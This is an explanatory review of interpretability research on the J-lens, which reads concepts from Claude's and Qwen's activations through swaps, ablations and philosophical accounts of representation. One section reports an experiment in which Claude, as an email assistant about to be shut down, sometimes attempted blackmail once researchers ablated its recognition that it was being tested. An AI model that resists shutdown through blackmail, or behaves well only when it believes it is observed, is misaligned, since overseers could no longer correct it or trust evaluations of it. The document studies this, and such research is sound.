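where $z_w(h)$ is the token's logit in the original run, and $z_w(h')$ is its logit after ablation of the direction. This answers a question on the top rung of Pearl's ladder: would the output have been different in this particular case?

The measurement requires a new partial run for each direction and position, while the lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer to cover the whole vocabulary. The result also depends on where the researcher looks for the effect. A direction may have no effect on the next token but still matter fifty tokens later, and by then random sampling may have made the two runs diverge anyway. Ablation may also remove too little of a concept. In Nanda's view, J-lens vectors are noisy approximations of the directions the model uses, so ablating one will remove only a fraction of the concept. If the output stays the same, the rest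 of the concept may have been enough to produce it.

An option that takes less computation is to compute a Jacobian for the prompt under study, without averaging it with others. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses such Jacobians to trace a model's prediction back to individual tokens in the prompt, for example in translation or in continuing a series of numbers. A commenter on Nanda's review describes a variant that reproduces the model's output exactly, as a linear function of the input, by holding certain nonlinear parts of the network fixed at the values they took on this prompt. But changing the activation would also change those values, so even an exact description of one run may not predict the effect of altering that run.

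### Why the authors average anyway

Gurnee and colleagues know of methods that work on one input at a time. They say the J-lens gives up exactness on any one prompt to get a map that doesn't depend on context. To find a general disposition to say a word, they look for representations that are "poised to be spoken about, should the occasion arise".

A model can be disposed to say "lightning" while it writes about something else, just as a glass is fragile while it sits safely in a cupboard. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked it to report what it noticed. They added the J-lens vector for a word such as "lightning" to the activations on the user's message, and started Claude's reply with a claim to have detected something. In most trials, Claude then named the right word. It didn't say the word earlier in the reply, so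 the added vector strongly affected what Claude said only once the reply called for a report. An average over contexts is suited to finding directions like this, whose effect depends on a situation that may not have arisen yet.

A Jacobian from a single text would often give the direction a less useful label. In the two-coordinate model, for example, the Jacobian from context A ranked "eight" above "spider". The average can identify the concept because it discards information about how the concept is used in a particular text.

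The average effect is also the right quantity for someone who has to treat all texts alike. A health authority deciding whether to pay for a drug needs its average effect, even though a doctor would rather know its effect on a particular patient. Similarly, a researcher who has to apply the same nudge to every text can use Murphy and Brostow's result about the average effect to choose which nudge to apply.

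An average also depends on the texts it is taken over, which here are 128 tokens long. The commentator antra, quoted in thezvi's *No Space Like J-Space*, objects that circuits active only in longer contexts contribute nothing to such an average, although researchers then apply the lens to transcripts thousands of tokens long. The effects may well carry over to longer texts, but the average over short ones gives no evidence that they do.

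### Small nudges and large changes

The readout and the examples so far rely on the approximation that three units of a direction have three times the effect of one. Yan and colleagues note that this approximation is usable over a smaller range where the network's response curves sharply.

Suppose a direction has no effect on the logit of "fake" until the activation contains one unit of it. Between one and two units, the logit rises steadily by 5, and beyond two units it stays level. At three units, a small change has no effect, so the slope is 0, but removing the direction would lower the logit by 5. At 1.5 units, the slope is 5, and multiplying it by the amount gives an estimated contribution of 7.5, but removing the direction would lower the logit by only 2.5. Averaging doesn't cause these errors, which would occur even with a Jacobian computed on the text of the run itself.

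Claude responds in this abrupt way to some inputs. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, and replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. Across 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, they gradually shifted the mixture from one country to the other. In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network onward, the activation stayed close to what the first country would have produced until the mixture reached a threshold, then switched sharply to what the second would have produced. A small change to the mixture therefore had almost no effect except at the threshold, where the effect was large.

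In the same experiment, the average describes few of the individual runs. Gurnee and colleagues picked the mixture at which the activations, averaged over sentences, leaned towards neither country. In the middle and late layers, few individual activations were near the midpoint. The model had settled on one country in some sentences and on the other in the rest.

Most of this sharpening happens before the layers where the J-lens is readable, so it doesn't show that the remaining layers respond as abruptly. But networks often damp small changes to their activations. In several open models, a small push in a random direction barely affects the later layers, while a push beyond a certain size affects them strongly. One possible reason is that a model stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts' directions overlap. Activating one concept then adds small amounts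 of others, which the model has to suppress. If so, a concept could have a slope near zero when it is almost absent and still strongly affect the output at full strength.

A push from English towards Mandarin, along the average difference between matching texts, takes effect at a much smaller size than a random push does. Directions that the network uses may therefore stand out when researchers measure small effects. That would help explain why the lens finds meaningful directions, but it would not make the size of a slope a reliable guide to the size of an effect.

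### The language of a passage

Gurnee and colleagues provide the best evidence that a concept can be in the readout without affecting the answer. They gave Claude short prose passages whose language was obvious but never stated, and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depends on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches languages partway through. They swapped the J-lens vector of the true language with that of another language across the tokens of the question.

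When researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped its internal direction for Spanish with the one for French, Claude said the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and its answer for the currency used before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. But when Claude had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still noticed a French sentence that the researchers had inserted, which would not have stood out if Claude had been using the swapped direction to identify the passage's language.

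The results were similar over eight passages. The swap changed the answer on essentially every trial when Claude had to name the language or draw an inference from it, and it left the other two tasks largely unaffected. The name of the language appeared in the readouts at comparable rates in all four tasks, so someone with only the readouts could not have told from its presence whether the answer depended on it.

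The experiment used only eight passages, but the contrast between the tasks is too large to be a sampling accident. A more serious limitation is that the swap covered only the question. The passage was still in Spanish, and the model could use the unchanged activations on its words when it continued the text. The experiment therefore shows that continuation didn't depend on the Spanish direction at the question's tokens, but not whether it depended on that direction elsewhere. *J-Space* interprets the result as evidence that the model uses the same fact through at least two routes, and that the swap disrupts only the one used for explicit report and flexible reasoning.

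### The width of a line

In a second experiment, the information affected the output, but its name did not appear in the readout. To write text with a fixed line width, a writer has to track the length of each line. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude such passages and gave it one of three tasks: continue the text with line breaks in the right places, state the number of characters in a line, or give the first letter of that number when spelled out. At every position, they also applied a swap that changed counts in the forties to counts in the sixties.

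When Claude continued one passage, it broke the line at about the right column. No numbers appeared in the readouts, and the swap didn't move the line break. When Claude had to state the count, it answered "46". Numbers appeared in the readouts at twenty positions, and the swap changed the answer to "65", which is in the sixties but one less than the exact counterpart, 66. When Claude had to give the first letter of the count, it answered "F", for "forty-six". Numbers appeared at even more positions, although Claude never wrote one, and the swap changed the answer to "S".

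Across eleven passages, Claude did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial. Numbers were almost absent from the readouts when Claude only had to continue the text, moderately common when it had to state the count, and most common when it had to work out the first letter. The swap reliably changed the answers to both questions but not the position of the line breaks.

The unchanged line breaks add little to what the readouts had already shown, because swapping two directions changes almost nothing when the activation contains almost nothing of either. Claude must have kept some track of the line's length to break it correctly, but in a form that the lens doesn't show as a number.

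Something similar happens with grammar. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked which part of speech would come next, words for "adjective" appeared in the readouts at three positions in the passage. When they asked for the next word instead, no such words appeared in the readouts, but Claude still supplied an adjective.

### Automatic processing

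Gurnee and colleagues present these results as a discovery about the model. In global workspace theory, well-practised activities can run in dedicated circuits without being broadcast to the rest of the brain. Gurnee and colleagues think their results suggest a similar division in Claude, where explicit reports and flexible reasoning go through the J-space while automatic processing uses the same information by other means. On this interpretation, the theory predicts the unaffected Spanish continuation. Anthropic's public summary extends the idea to most of what a language model does.

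The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space is a prediction only if "automatic" is defined independently of the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues note that it isn't always obvious which tasks need the J-space, and suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that doesn't need it. thezvi remarks that they otherwise avoid defining it exactly. If they adopted this definition, the claim would be true by definition. The experiments would still show that one swap changes the answers to some questions about a passage and not to others, and that the division roughly matches what people can do without deliberate attention.

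This match comes partly from the choice of tasks. Gurnee and colleagues say they chose tasks where the distinction is clear, and they cannot predict whether an arbitrary new task will use the J-space. An auditor who finds "manipulation" in a readout while a model edits a file is usually dealing with a new task like this. Editing a file could be deliberate or routine in their sense, and the auditor would have to intervene on that run to find out which.

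## Do interventions show that the model reasons with these directions?

In the experiment with the Spanish passage, only the swap showed whether Claude's answer depended on the "Spanish" direction. Gurnee and colleagues ran many such interventions, which are the main evidence that the J-space takes part in reasoning. But researchers choose J-lens vectors for their effect on words, so changing an activation along them should change the model's words whether or not it reasons with them. An effect is therefore evidence of reasoning only if it goes beyond the word that the direction was chosen to promote.

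### Reporting a concept

The simplest experiments test an effect close to the one the vectors' construction guarantees. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of fourteen categories and then name it in a single word. Asked for a sport, Claude named soccer. After they swapped the J-lens vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", it named rugby. Across all categories, they chose replacements from outside the model's ten most likely answers, and the swap moved these into the top five on 88% of trials. This confirms that the vectors have the expected effect on output in runs that weren't used to compute them. But the result would be the same if the model used them only in the last step before producing its answer.

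To test whether another representation of the same concept would work equally well, the researchers built concept vectors without the lens. They recorded the activation just before Claude answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split each concept vector into a J-space component, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. When they rescaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swaps, swapping the J-space component succeeded on 59% of trials and swapping the remainder succeeded on 5%.

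The contrast is less surprising than it looks, because the procedure removes the directions that promote the concept's name from the concept vector, so what remains should be bad at promoting it. Rescaling also helps the J-space component, which makes up only about a quarter of the concept vector's length. Still, the 59% result shows that an ordinary activation, collected without the lens, contains enough of these directions to control what Claude reports.

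The injected-thoughts test, in which Claude named "lightning" after researchers added that vector to the user's message, gave a similar result. At its most effective strength, the J-space component of a concept vector led Claude to report the concept nearly as often as the J-lens vector did. The rest of the concept vector rarely produced a report, even at several times the strength, so rescaling can't fully explain the difference.

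To check whether the remainder's small effect passes through the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues also repeated the tests while clamping the relevant J-lens coordinates, which means holding them at their original values in every layer. The effect disappeared in the swap test and almost disappeared in the injection test. This result was almost guaranteed for a verbal report, because a token's J-lens vector in the last layers is nearly the same as its row of the unembedding. Fixing the amount of that vector there therefore nearly fixes the token's logit.

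In another experiment, researchers identified the 1% of attention heads (the units that move information between text positions) that best preserve and amplify J-lens vectors. Switching these heads off cut the rate at which Claude reported an injected concept from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads didn't reduce it. We learn more about the model itself from this experiment because the definition of the J-lens doesn't guarantee that a few heads specialise in carrying this content to where Claude needs it. But the heads might carry it only so that Claude can say it.

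### From the intermediate fact to the answer

Two-hop prompts provide better evidence because the answer isn't the word that the direction promotes. Replacing the "spider" vector with the "ant" vector made Claude answer 6, even though the calculation of the "ant" vector includes no mention of six legs.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, each time replacing the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. They counted a swap as successful if the answer implied by the replacement became the model's most likely next token. Swaps succeeded on 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and on 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A swap that only disrupted the computation would rarely lead to the one answer that fits the new concept.

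Failed swaps are harder to interpret. Nanda expects the noise in J-lens vectors to matter more when researchers change activations than when they only read them. A failed swap might therefore mean either that the model doesn't use the intermediate concept or that the vector doesn't match the model's representation of it.

In another experiment, only the prompt linked the swapped concept to the answer. Claude saw a series of its past choices between A and B, ending with A, and had to decide whether to repeat its last choice or switch. In one version of the prompt, the last outcome had made Claude happy, and in the other it had made Claude sad. Both versions mentioned both strategies, but the readout at the end of the prompt showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. When the researchers swapped these directions between the versions, Claude chose B in the happy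 version and A in the sad one.

"Switch" leads to B here only because the last choice was A, so the model has to combine the strategy with the history. Nanda finds this case particularly convincing and has essentially no other explanation for it. Ending the history with B would be a good check, because the same swap should then have the opposite effect on the letter.

### Is the answer already in the swap?

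If the "spider" vector overlaps with the one for "8", and "ant" with "6", the swap could change the answer directly, without any intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping either the intermediate concept or the answer itself in different ranges of layers. If the intermediate swap worked only because of this overlap, both swaps should start working at the same depth. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network than the answer swap.

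This test is incomplete because a swap exchanges amounts that the activation already contains. In layers before the model has worked out "8", the activation contains little of either answer, so swapping the answers directly changes almost nothing. An "ant" vector that overlapped with "6" could still add some "6" in those layers. A fairer test would add the "6" vector in the earlier layers instead of swapping it in.

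Nanda considers a related explanation, in which some facts are built into the geometry of the directions. Take the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The direction for "Paris" might be roughly the direction for "France" plus a general direction $c$ for capital cities:

$$u_{\text{Paris}} \approx u_{\text{France}} + c$$

The model could then work out in parallel that the answer is related to France and that it is a capital, and add the two directions. Replacing "France" with "China" would give $u_{\text{China}} + c$, which is close to the direction for "Beijing" if the same relation holds for China. The swap would produce the right answer even though the model never looked up the capital of a country.

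Nanda thinks this is unlikely in Claude. If "France" and "Paris" both expressed a general Frenchness, swapping either should work about equally well, but in the layers between the intermediate concept and the answer, swapping the intermediate concept worked much better than swapping the answer. This argument relies on the same comparison of swaps, so it has the same gap. An experiment on arithmetic and the choice between A and B are better evidence against both explanations.

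### Arithmetic and rhyme

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it correctly answered 49. The intermediate results are 21 and 42. In the readout, 21 reached the top about 71% of the way through the network, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the last few layers.

They then used directions that do not come from the lens to test whether these depths matter for the answer. For each intermediate result, they averaged the activations over many prompts where it had its true value and over many where it had another value. They added the difference between the two averages to the activation at a single layer. Changing 21 altered the answer only at around 71% depth, changing 42 only at around 79%, and changing 49 only near the end. Nanda notes that the agreement between the two methods rules out many ways the J-lens result could be spurious. The differences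 also come from activations the model produces by itself, so adding them is less likely to push the model into an unnatural state.

On the same prompt, swaps of J-lens vectors in Sonnet 4.5 made each of these answers the model's top prediction:

| Original concept | Replacement | Implied calculation | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| 21 | 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
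| "doubled" | "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

The first two swaps are hard to explain without intermediate steps. Both use the same prompt and the same replacement, but the answer depends on which number 63 replaces. The model seems to carry out the operations that remain after the changed step. If the vector for 63 simply contained an answer, it should push the model towards the same one both times.

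However, much of the calculation takes place outside the J-space. Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen there. Swapping 7 made the implied answer more likely, but still less likely than 49. When Gurnee and colleagues traced the influences on the answer through the layers, most passed through parts of the activations outside the J-space. They traced only one prompt in this detail.

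In the rhyme experiment, Claude was given the line "The soldier marched into the night," and had to complete the couplet. At the start of the second line, the readout already showed "fight", and Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." Swapping "fight" for "light" made the line end in "morning light" instead. The lens averages over effects on later words, so the "light" vector should make the model say "light" later. The change from "coming" to "morning" is more interesting because it shows the planned ending affecting an earlier word. Nanda takes this as evidence that the model works out which words would lead naturally to the rhyme. But "morning" and "light" often occur together, so the "light" vector might also promote "morning" directly. A cleaner test would use a rhyme word that isn't so often paired with another word.

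### One direction, many questions

If the model has a general representation of France, different parts of the network should be able to use it for different purposes. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts about France's capital, language, continent and other properties. They replaced the "France" vector with the "China" vector in the same way each time, and Claude answered with China's capital, language and continent.

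The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and twelve swaps for each question. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and in 101 at double strength. Results at normal strength varied widely between categories. Swaps of countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, months some of the time, animals rarely, and number words in none of 48. In most of the failures, Claude still gave the original answer, often with the new one further down its list of predictions.

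Swaps tended to fail when the original concept's J-lens vector was only weakly present. For number words, Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions other than the J-lens vectors for number words.

The test therefore supports a general, reusable representation mainly for countries. But Nanda gives countries and their capitals as an example of facts that might be built into the geometry of the directions. If they are, the same "China" vector could produce different answers when added to a "capital city" direction in one prompt and a "language" direction in another. The arithmetic swaps are better evidence that later steps operate on the new value, but they cover far fewer cases.

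### Splitting the intermediate concept

The two-hop swaps show that J-lens vectors can change an answer, but not that they matter more than other representations of the same concept. To compare them, Gurnee and colleagues fitted a probe for each intermediate concept. The probe for China, for example, was the average activation over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different questions about it, minus the average over all intermediate concepts. They then split each probe into a J-space component, made of up to 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component typically explained 10–15% of the probe's variance.

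| Direction of the swap | Trials that gave the new answer |
|---|---|
| J-lens vector | 60% |
| J-space component of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates clamped | 6% |

These results come from 90 two-hop prompts. The difference between 61% and 28% is partly due to how the J-lens works. Its vectors lie along directions that the later layers respond to strongly on average, so a change along them should have a larger effect on many outputs, not just on the word in question. This doesn't explain why the change so often produces the correct new answer.

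The clamp is more informative here than in the test of verbal reports, because holding the amount of "China" constant doesn't directly fix the logit of "Beijing". The remainder could still have affected the answer by another route, but its success rate fell from 28% to 6% under the clamp. The later layers therefore seem to convert most of the useful information in the remainder into J-space form before they use it. However, the clamp covers every word in the probe's J-space component, so if some of these words are closely related to the answer, it may block the answer as well as the intermediate concept.

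### The interpretability illusion

An intervention can also succeed by creating a state that the model never enters by itself. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can happen even when the effect looks exactly like that of changing a concept. They studied a method called activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run into another. In the version they examined, researchers copy only the part along one direction $v$, which has length 1. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations in runs A and B, the patched activation in run B is

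$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v$$

For the patch to change the output, the two runs must differ along $v$, and the later layers must respond to changes along $v$. These two properties don't show that the model uses $v$ to represent whatever differs between the runs, because $v$ can get them from two unrelated directions. The first can come from a disconnected direction, which differs between the runs but which no later part of the model responds to, and the second from a dormant direction, which could change the output but has the same value in both runs.

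Suppose that an activation consists of two numbers and the output depends only on the second. The activation is $(2, 0)$ in run A and $(0, 0)$ in run B. The first number is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it stays the same across runs. Copying the whole activation from A to B doesn't change the output, because the second number stays at 0. But suppose we copy only the component along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. This component is $\sqrt2$ in run A and 0 in run B, so the patch changes run B's activation from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The second number is now 1, which changes the output. The patch created this pathway, since the second number never varies in the model's own runs.

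Makelov and colleagues found real cases of this illusion in MLP layers. In one task, a model had to complete a sentence about two people with the right name. They used optimization to find a direction whose patch had the desired effect, in a layer that earlier work had judged to contribute almost nothing. Patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer increased it by 8%. They also found the illusion in factual recall, which may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing parts of a model that don't seem to store it.

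In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that effects of this kind can still be meaningful, according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026). The mathematics leaves some room for that view, because the same layer can be described as containing two directions that both affect the output but normally cancel each other. On that description, the patch would expose something that the model really does represent. Makelov and colleagues point out this possibility, but they think it is unlikely because their results suggest that such pairs would have to exist in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model.

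*Whose Effect Is It?* identifies problems with two safeguards against illusory directions. Comparing an intervention with a patch of the whole activation doesn't neatly separate real directions from illusory ones, because even the direction that Makelov and colleagues confirmed as genuine with other evidence had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at the same place. Keeping the change small isn't reliable either, because a patch along one direction can activate a dormant pathway even though it is never larger than the natural difference between the two runs. In the example with two numbers, the natural difference has length 2 and the patch about 1.4.

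J-lens swaps are less exposed to this illusion. Gurnee and colleagues intervene on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider it less likely. The units inside an MLP layer affect the rest of the model only through a matrix that discards many directions, so disconnected directions are plentiful there. The method for finding J-lens vectors also excludes directions that are disconnected everywhere. If small changes along a direction $n$ have no effect on the last layer in any text, then $J_\ell\, n = 0$, and for every token $w$

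$$v_w^\top n = u_w^\top J_\ell\, n = 0$$

A J-lens vector therefore has no component along such a direction. Researchers also compute the vectors in advance from other texts, so they don't search for a direction that makes a particular swap succeed.

A weaker form of the illusion remains possible. Part of the "spider" vector might be connected to the output only because the model may have to produce the word "spider" later, while another part could influence the number of legs but is normally dormant in such prompts. The swap would exchange both parts. The arithmetic experiment makes this less plausible for 21 and 42, because averaged differences between natural activations had the same effect at the same depths.

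### Removing the whole J-space

The interventions described so far each targeted one concept. Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every text position, over narrower or wider ranges of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens so that the ablation would not simply prevent the model from saying its answer.

The heaviest ablation reduced the model's accuracy on two-hop questions from almost perfect to nearly zero. It changed predictions on ordinary text much less. When it did change a prediction, the model often gave a plausible but generic continuation instead, for example when it had to infer a botanist's nationality from the name of a species.

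Gurnee and colleagues then tested Claude on fourteen tasks. It still did well at answering multiple-choice exam questions, finding an answer in a passage, recognising sentiment and judging whether sentences are grammatical. It did much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at trivia questions, analogies, summaries, translation, deciphering a simple code and writing sonnets. They conclude that Claude needs the J-space to infer something abstract from the context and use it flexibly.

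The tasks also differ in the kind of answer they require. The exam and trivia questions both test factual knowledge, but the exam requires only a letter, while the trivia questions require the model to produce a name. The ablation spares likely next tokens but not words the model has planned for slightly later in its output. It may therefore harm translations and sonnets by removing planned words, whether or not those tasks involve reasoning. This objection is weaker for two-hop questions with a one-word answer.

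On the same mathematical word problems, the ablation did much less harm when Claude wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately. If the damage came mainly from losing planned words, the ablation should have harmed the longer written solutions more. The result fits better with the idea that the J-space holds intermediate results, which Claude no longer has to keep there once it has written them down.

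### When the intervention changes the text

Gurnee and colleagues also used ablation to study whether Claude behaves well because it recognises it is being tested. They made Sonnet 4.5 an assistant with access to email at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout as Claude read the prompt.

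The researchers ablated the J-lens vectors of 28 such tokens, including "scenario", "simulation" and "testing", and collected 30 responses to each of six versions of the prompt. The share of responses in which Claude called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Claude still refused in most responses, usually because it considered blackmail wrong. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that recognising the test is one cause of the good behaviour, and that J-lens vectors carry this recognition.

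Nanda offers a more mundane explanation, that the ablation might work entirely by changing what Claude writes before it acts, without removing any silent recognition that the situation is a test. Ablating these vectors makes Claude less likely to write words like "fake" or "scenario". What Claude does next depends on what it has already written, so if it never writes that the situation is a test, it is less likely to behave as if it were one. The two-hop and arithmetic swaps avoid this problem because researchers measure their effect on the very next token, before the model has written anything.

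Nanda still expects some real effect, because Claude never attempted blackmail in the original responses, even when it didn't mention a test. About 52 of the 180 original responses didn't mention a test. After the ablation, about 175 didn't, and 13 attempts among them would be a rate of about 7%. At that rate, 52 responses would contain no attempts only about 2% of the time, which gives Nanda's argument some support. But this calculation treats the two groups as comparable, and the original responses that didn't mention a test may have come mostly from versions of the prompt that were less likely to provoke blackmail.

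A direct test would prevent Claude from writing the 28 tokens but leave its activations alone. If blackmail became equally common, the change in the text would be enough to explain it.

### Results on an open model

All the experiments on the J-space described so far used Claude, whose internal activations are not available to outsiders. Nanda and two colleagues repeated several of them on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, with mixed results:

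| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the concept that the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model which concept to keep in mind | Moderate success |
| Prompts in other languages | Replicated, for both readouts and swaps |
| Misspelled words | Replicated |
| Passages that hint at an unnamed concept | Low scores, but the team counts it as a replication |
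| Two-hop questions | Swaps worked, but swapping the answer worked better |
| Rhyme and arithmetic | Failed to replicate |

The team had to write new test questions suited to a weaker model, and says it did little to refine them. It says the failures on rhyme and arithmetic may be due to its own mistakes or to Qwen's more limited abilities. In separate work, it found that steering Qwen away from certain Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does it mean" made the model miss puns, but this work did not test Anthropic's results.

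Nanda regards the core claims as replicated, which is fair for the claims that J-lens vectors reveal unstated concepts and that changing them can affect the output. The evidence that Qwen reasons in steps is much weaker. The arithmetic results, which are some of the best evidence against the rival explanations in Claude, didn't replicate. On two-hop questions in Qwen, swapping the answer was more effective throughout than swapping the intermediate concept, whereas in Claude the intermediate swap took effect earlier. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and included many pairs like France and Paris, whose directions may be related by simple addition. If so, the successful swaps on these questions don't show that Qwen identifies the country first and then looks up its capital.

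## Does the word attached to a direction say what the direction means?

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguishes what a signal causes from what it means with the example of a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass breaks because of the pitch of the sound, and it would still have broken if the words had meant something else or nothing.

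The "spider" direction could be like the soprano's note. Swapping it for "ant" changes Claude's answer from 8 to 6, so it has an effect. But the later layers respond only to numbers, and those numbers could have this effect whether or not they were about spiders. Philosophers use "content" to mean what a state is about. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) asks what makes a representation one of cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. It also notes that machine-learning researchers sometimes use "representation" for any pattern of activations, whether or not it has a definite content. This usage makes it easy to move from saying that the model has a representation to saying that it represents a spider, but the second claim needs further evidence.

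### Where content could come from

Dretske starts from what causes a state. Smoke, for example, carries information about the fire that causes it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), which applies such theories to language models, points out that for Dretske this kind of information is always true. If there is no fire, the smoke doesn't carry the information that there is one. Representations can be false, so Dretske also appeals to functions. A fuel gauge has the function of showing how much petrol is in the tank, so it misrepresents the level when its needle sticks.

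A gauge gets its function from its designers, but Dretske argues that an animal's internal state can get one through learning. Suppose a bird's brain enters a certain state whenever the bird sees a poisonous butterfly, and the bird learns to avoid whatever triggers that state. Learning connected the state to avoidance because the state indicated a poisonous butterfly, so its meaning helps explain its effect. By contrast, the meaning of a soprano's words doesn't help explain why her voice shatters a glass. If a harmless butterfly that looks similar later triggers the bird's state, the state misrepresents that butterfly as poisonous.

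Training could do the same for a language model. Later layers may have come to produce "eight" in response to the "spider" direction because the direction was active in texts about spiders and producing "eight" there improved the model's predictions. The direction's content would then help explain its effect. To check this, researchers would have to track both what activates the direction and what it does throughout training.

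Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), explains what a state means by looking at its consumers, the processes that use it. A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and other bees fly in a direction and for a distance that depend on the dance. Their flight does its job only if there is nectar where they land, so for Millikan the dance means that there is nectar at that place. A frog may snap at any small, dark, moving object, but snapping feeds it only if the object is food. On Millikan's account, the frog's internal state therefore means food, whereas an account based on the state's causes would say it means "small, dark, moving object".

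An internal state usually correlates with many things. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea argues that the state's content is given by the relation that explains the system's success at a task. Suppose an activation correlates both with spiders and with the style of nature magazines, where spiders often appear. If a model relies on this activation to get the number of legs right, the correlation with spiders explains its success and the correlation with magazines doesn't, so on Shea's account the activation represents spiders.

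*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends theories of this kind to machine-learning researchers because a state has causal and statistical relations to too many things for those relations alone to determine its content. It adds that Shea's attention to consumers makes mechanistic analysis essential for finding out what a language model represents. The three theories therefore call for different evidence about a J-lens vector: which texts activate the direction, what later layers do with it, and which relation makes the answers correct.

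### What the label records

The label on a J-lens vector comes only from the vector's effects on output. Researchers don't check whether the "spider" direction is active in texts about spiders.

This way of labelling is closer to Millikan's theory than to the other two, but it doesn't meet her requirements. The label records which word the direction makes more probable, but not the conditions under which saying that word would be correct. It also leaves out other uses of the direction, such as retrieving how many legs an animal has.

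The words a direction promotes are indirectly connected to the texts that activate it, which may explain why the labels are so often apt. If a model's activations often promoted "spider" in texts that had nothing to do with spiders, the model would predict text less well, and training would tend to correct this. So the word a direction promotes is some evidence about which texts activate it. The evidence is weaker for a direction that rarely leads to the word in practice, because training then has less to correct.

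The connection also doesn't show which sense of a word is meant when the word has several. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, applied the logit lens to the small open model Qwen3.5-2B on the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". "Bug" scored far above "insect". But the unembedding has only one row for "bug", so the word would look the same in a readout from a text about beetles. They approximated every unembedding row as a combination of shared features and calculated how much each feature contributed to the difference between the two scores. The largest contributions came from features associated with software defects.

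The method also worked on a benchmark of twenty ambiguous words. For each sense of a word, He and colleagues chose the eight features whose contributions best distinguished it from the other senses. In new texts, these features identified the right sense with about 90% accuracy, compared with 41% when the researchers shuffled the sense labels used to choose the features. The model's state therefore contained information about the relevant sense that the word in the readout did not show. The J-lens has the same limitation, because each of its vectors also comes from a single unembedding row.

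Labels also depend on the texts used for averaging. He et al. gave Qwen3.5-9B a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK. For the same activation at layer 26, a J-lens computed from English texts ranked "London" first, while one computed from Chinese texts ranked 伦敦, the Chinese name for London, first. On Ministral-3-8B, English and Chinese lenses gave different top words for 64–100% of 80 prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses computed from different samples of the same language gave different top words for only 1–10%.

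"London" and 伦敦 name the same city, so the choice of lens hardly affects what the direction seems to be about here, but it does affect claims about the language in which a model reasons. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"). The readout showed the English words "big" and "bigger" before Claude answered 大 ("big"). Replacing the directions for these words with the directions for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长 ("long"). They suggest that Claude in some sense "thinks in English" in its middle layers. But a lens computed from Chinese texts might have labeled the same state in Chinese, and the swap could have worked just as well under that label.

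When the English and Chinese lenses ranked different words first, the same feature contributed most to both words' scores in 44% of cases on Qwen and about 60% on Ministral. In the other cases, the two words might differ in meaning as well as language.

### Information and use

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the Stanford philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes directly testable conditions for when a model's activations represent a property of its input, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), which compares Harding's conditions with its own, the activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

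Some J-lens vectors clearly carry information about the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. "Orange" then ranked first over a range of layers, although neither the copied sentence nor Claude's output was related to fruit. In many similar trials, the target concept almost never appeared when the prompt didn't mention it.

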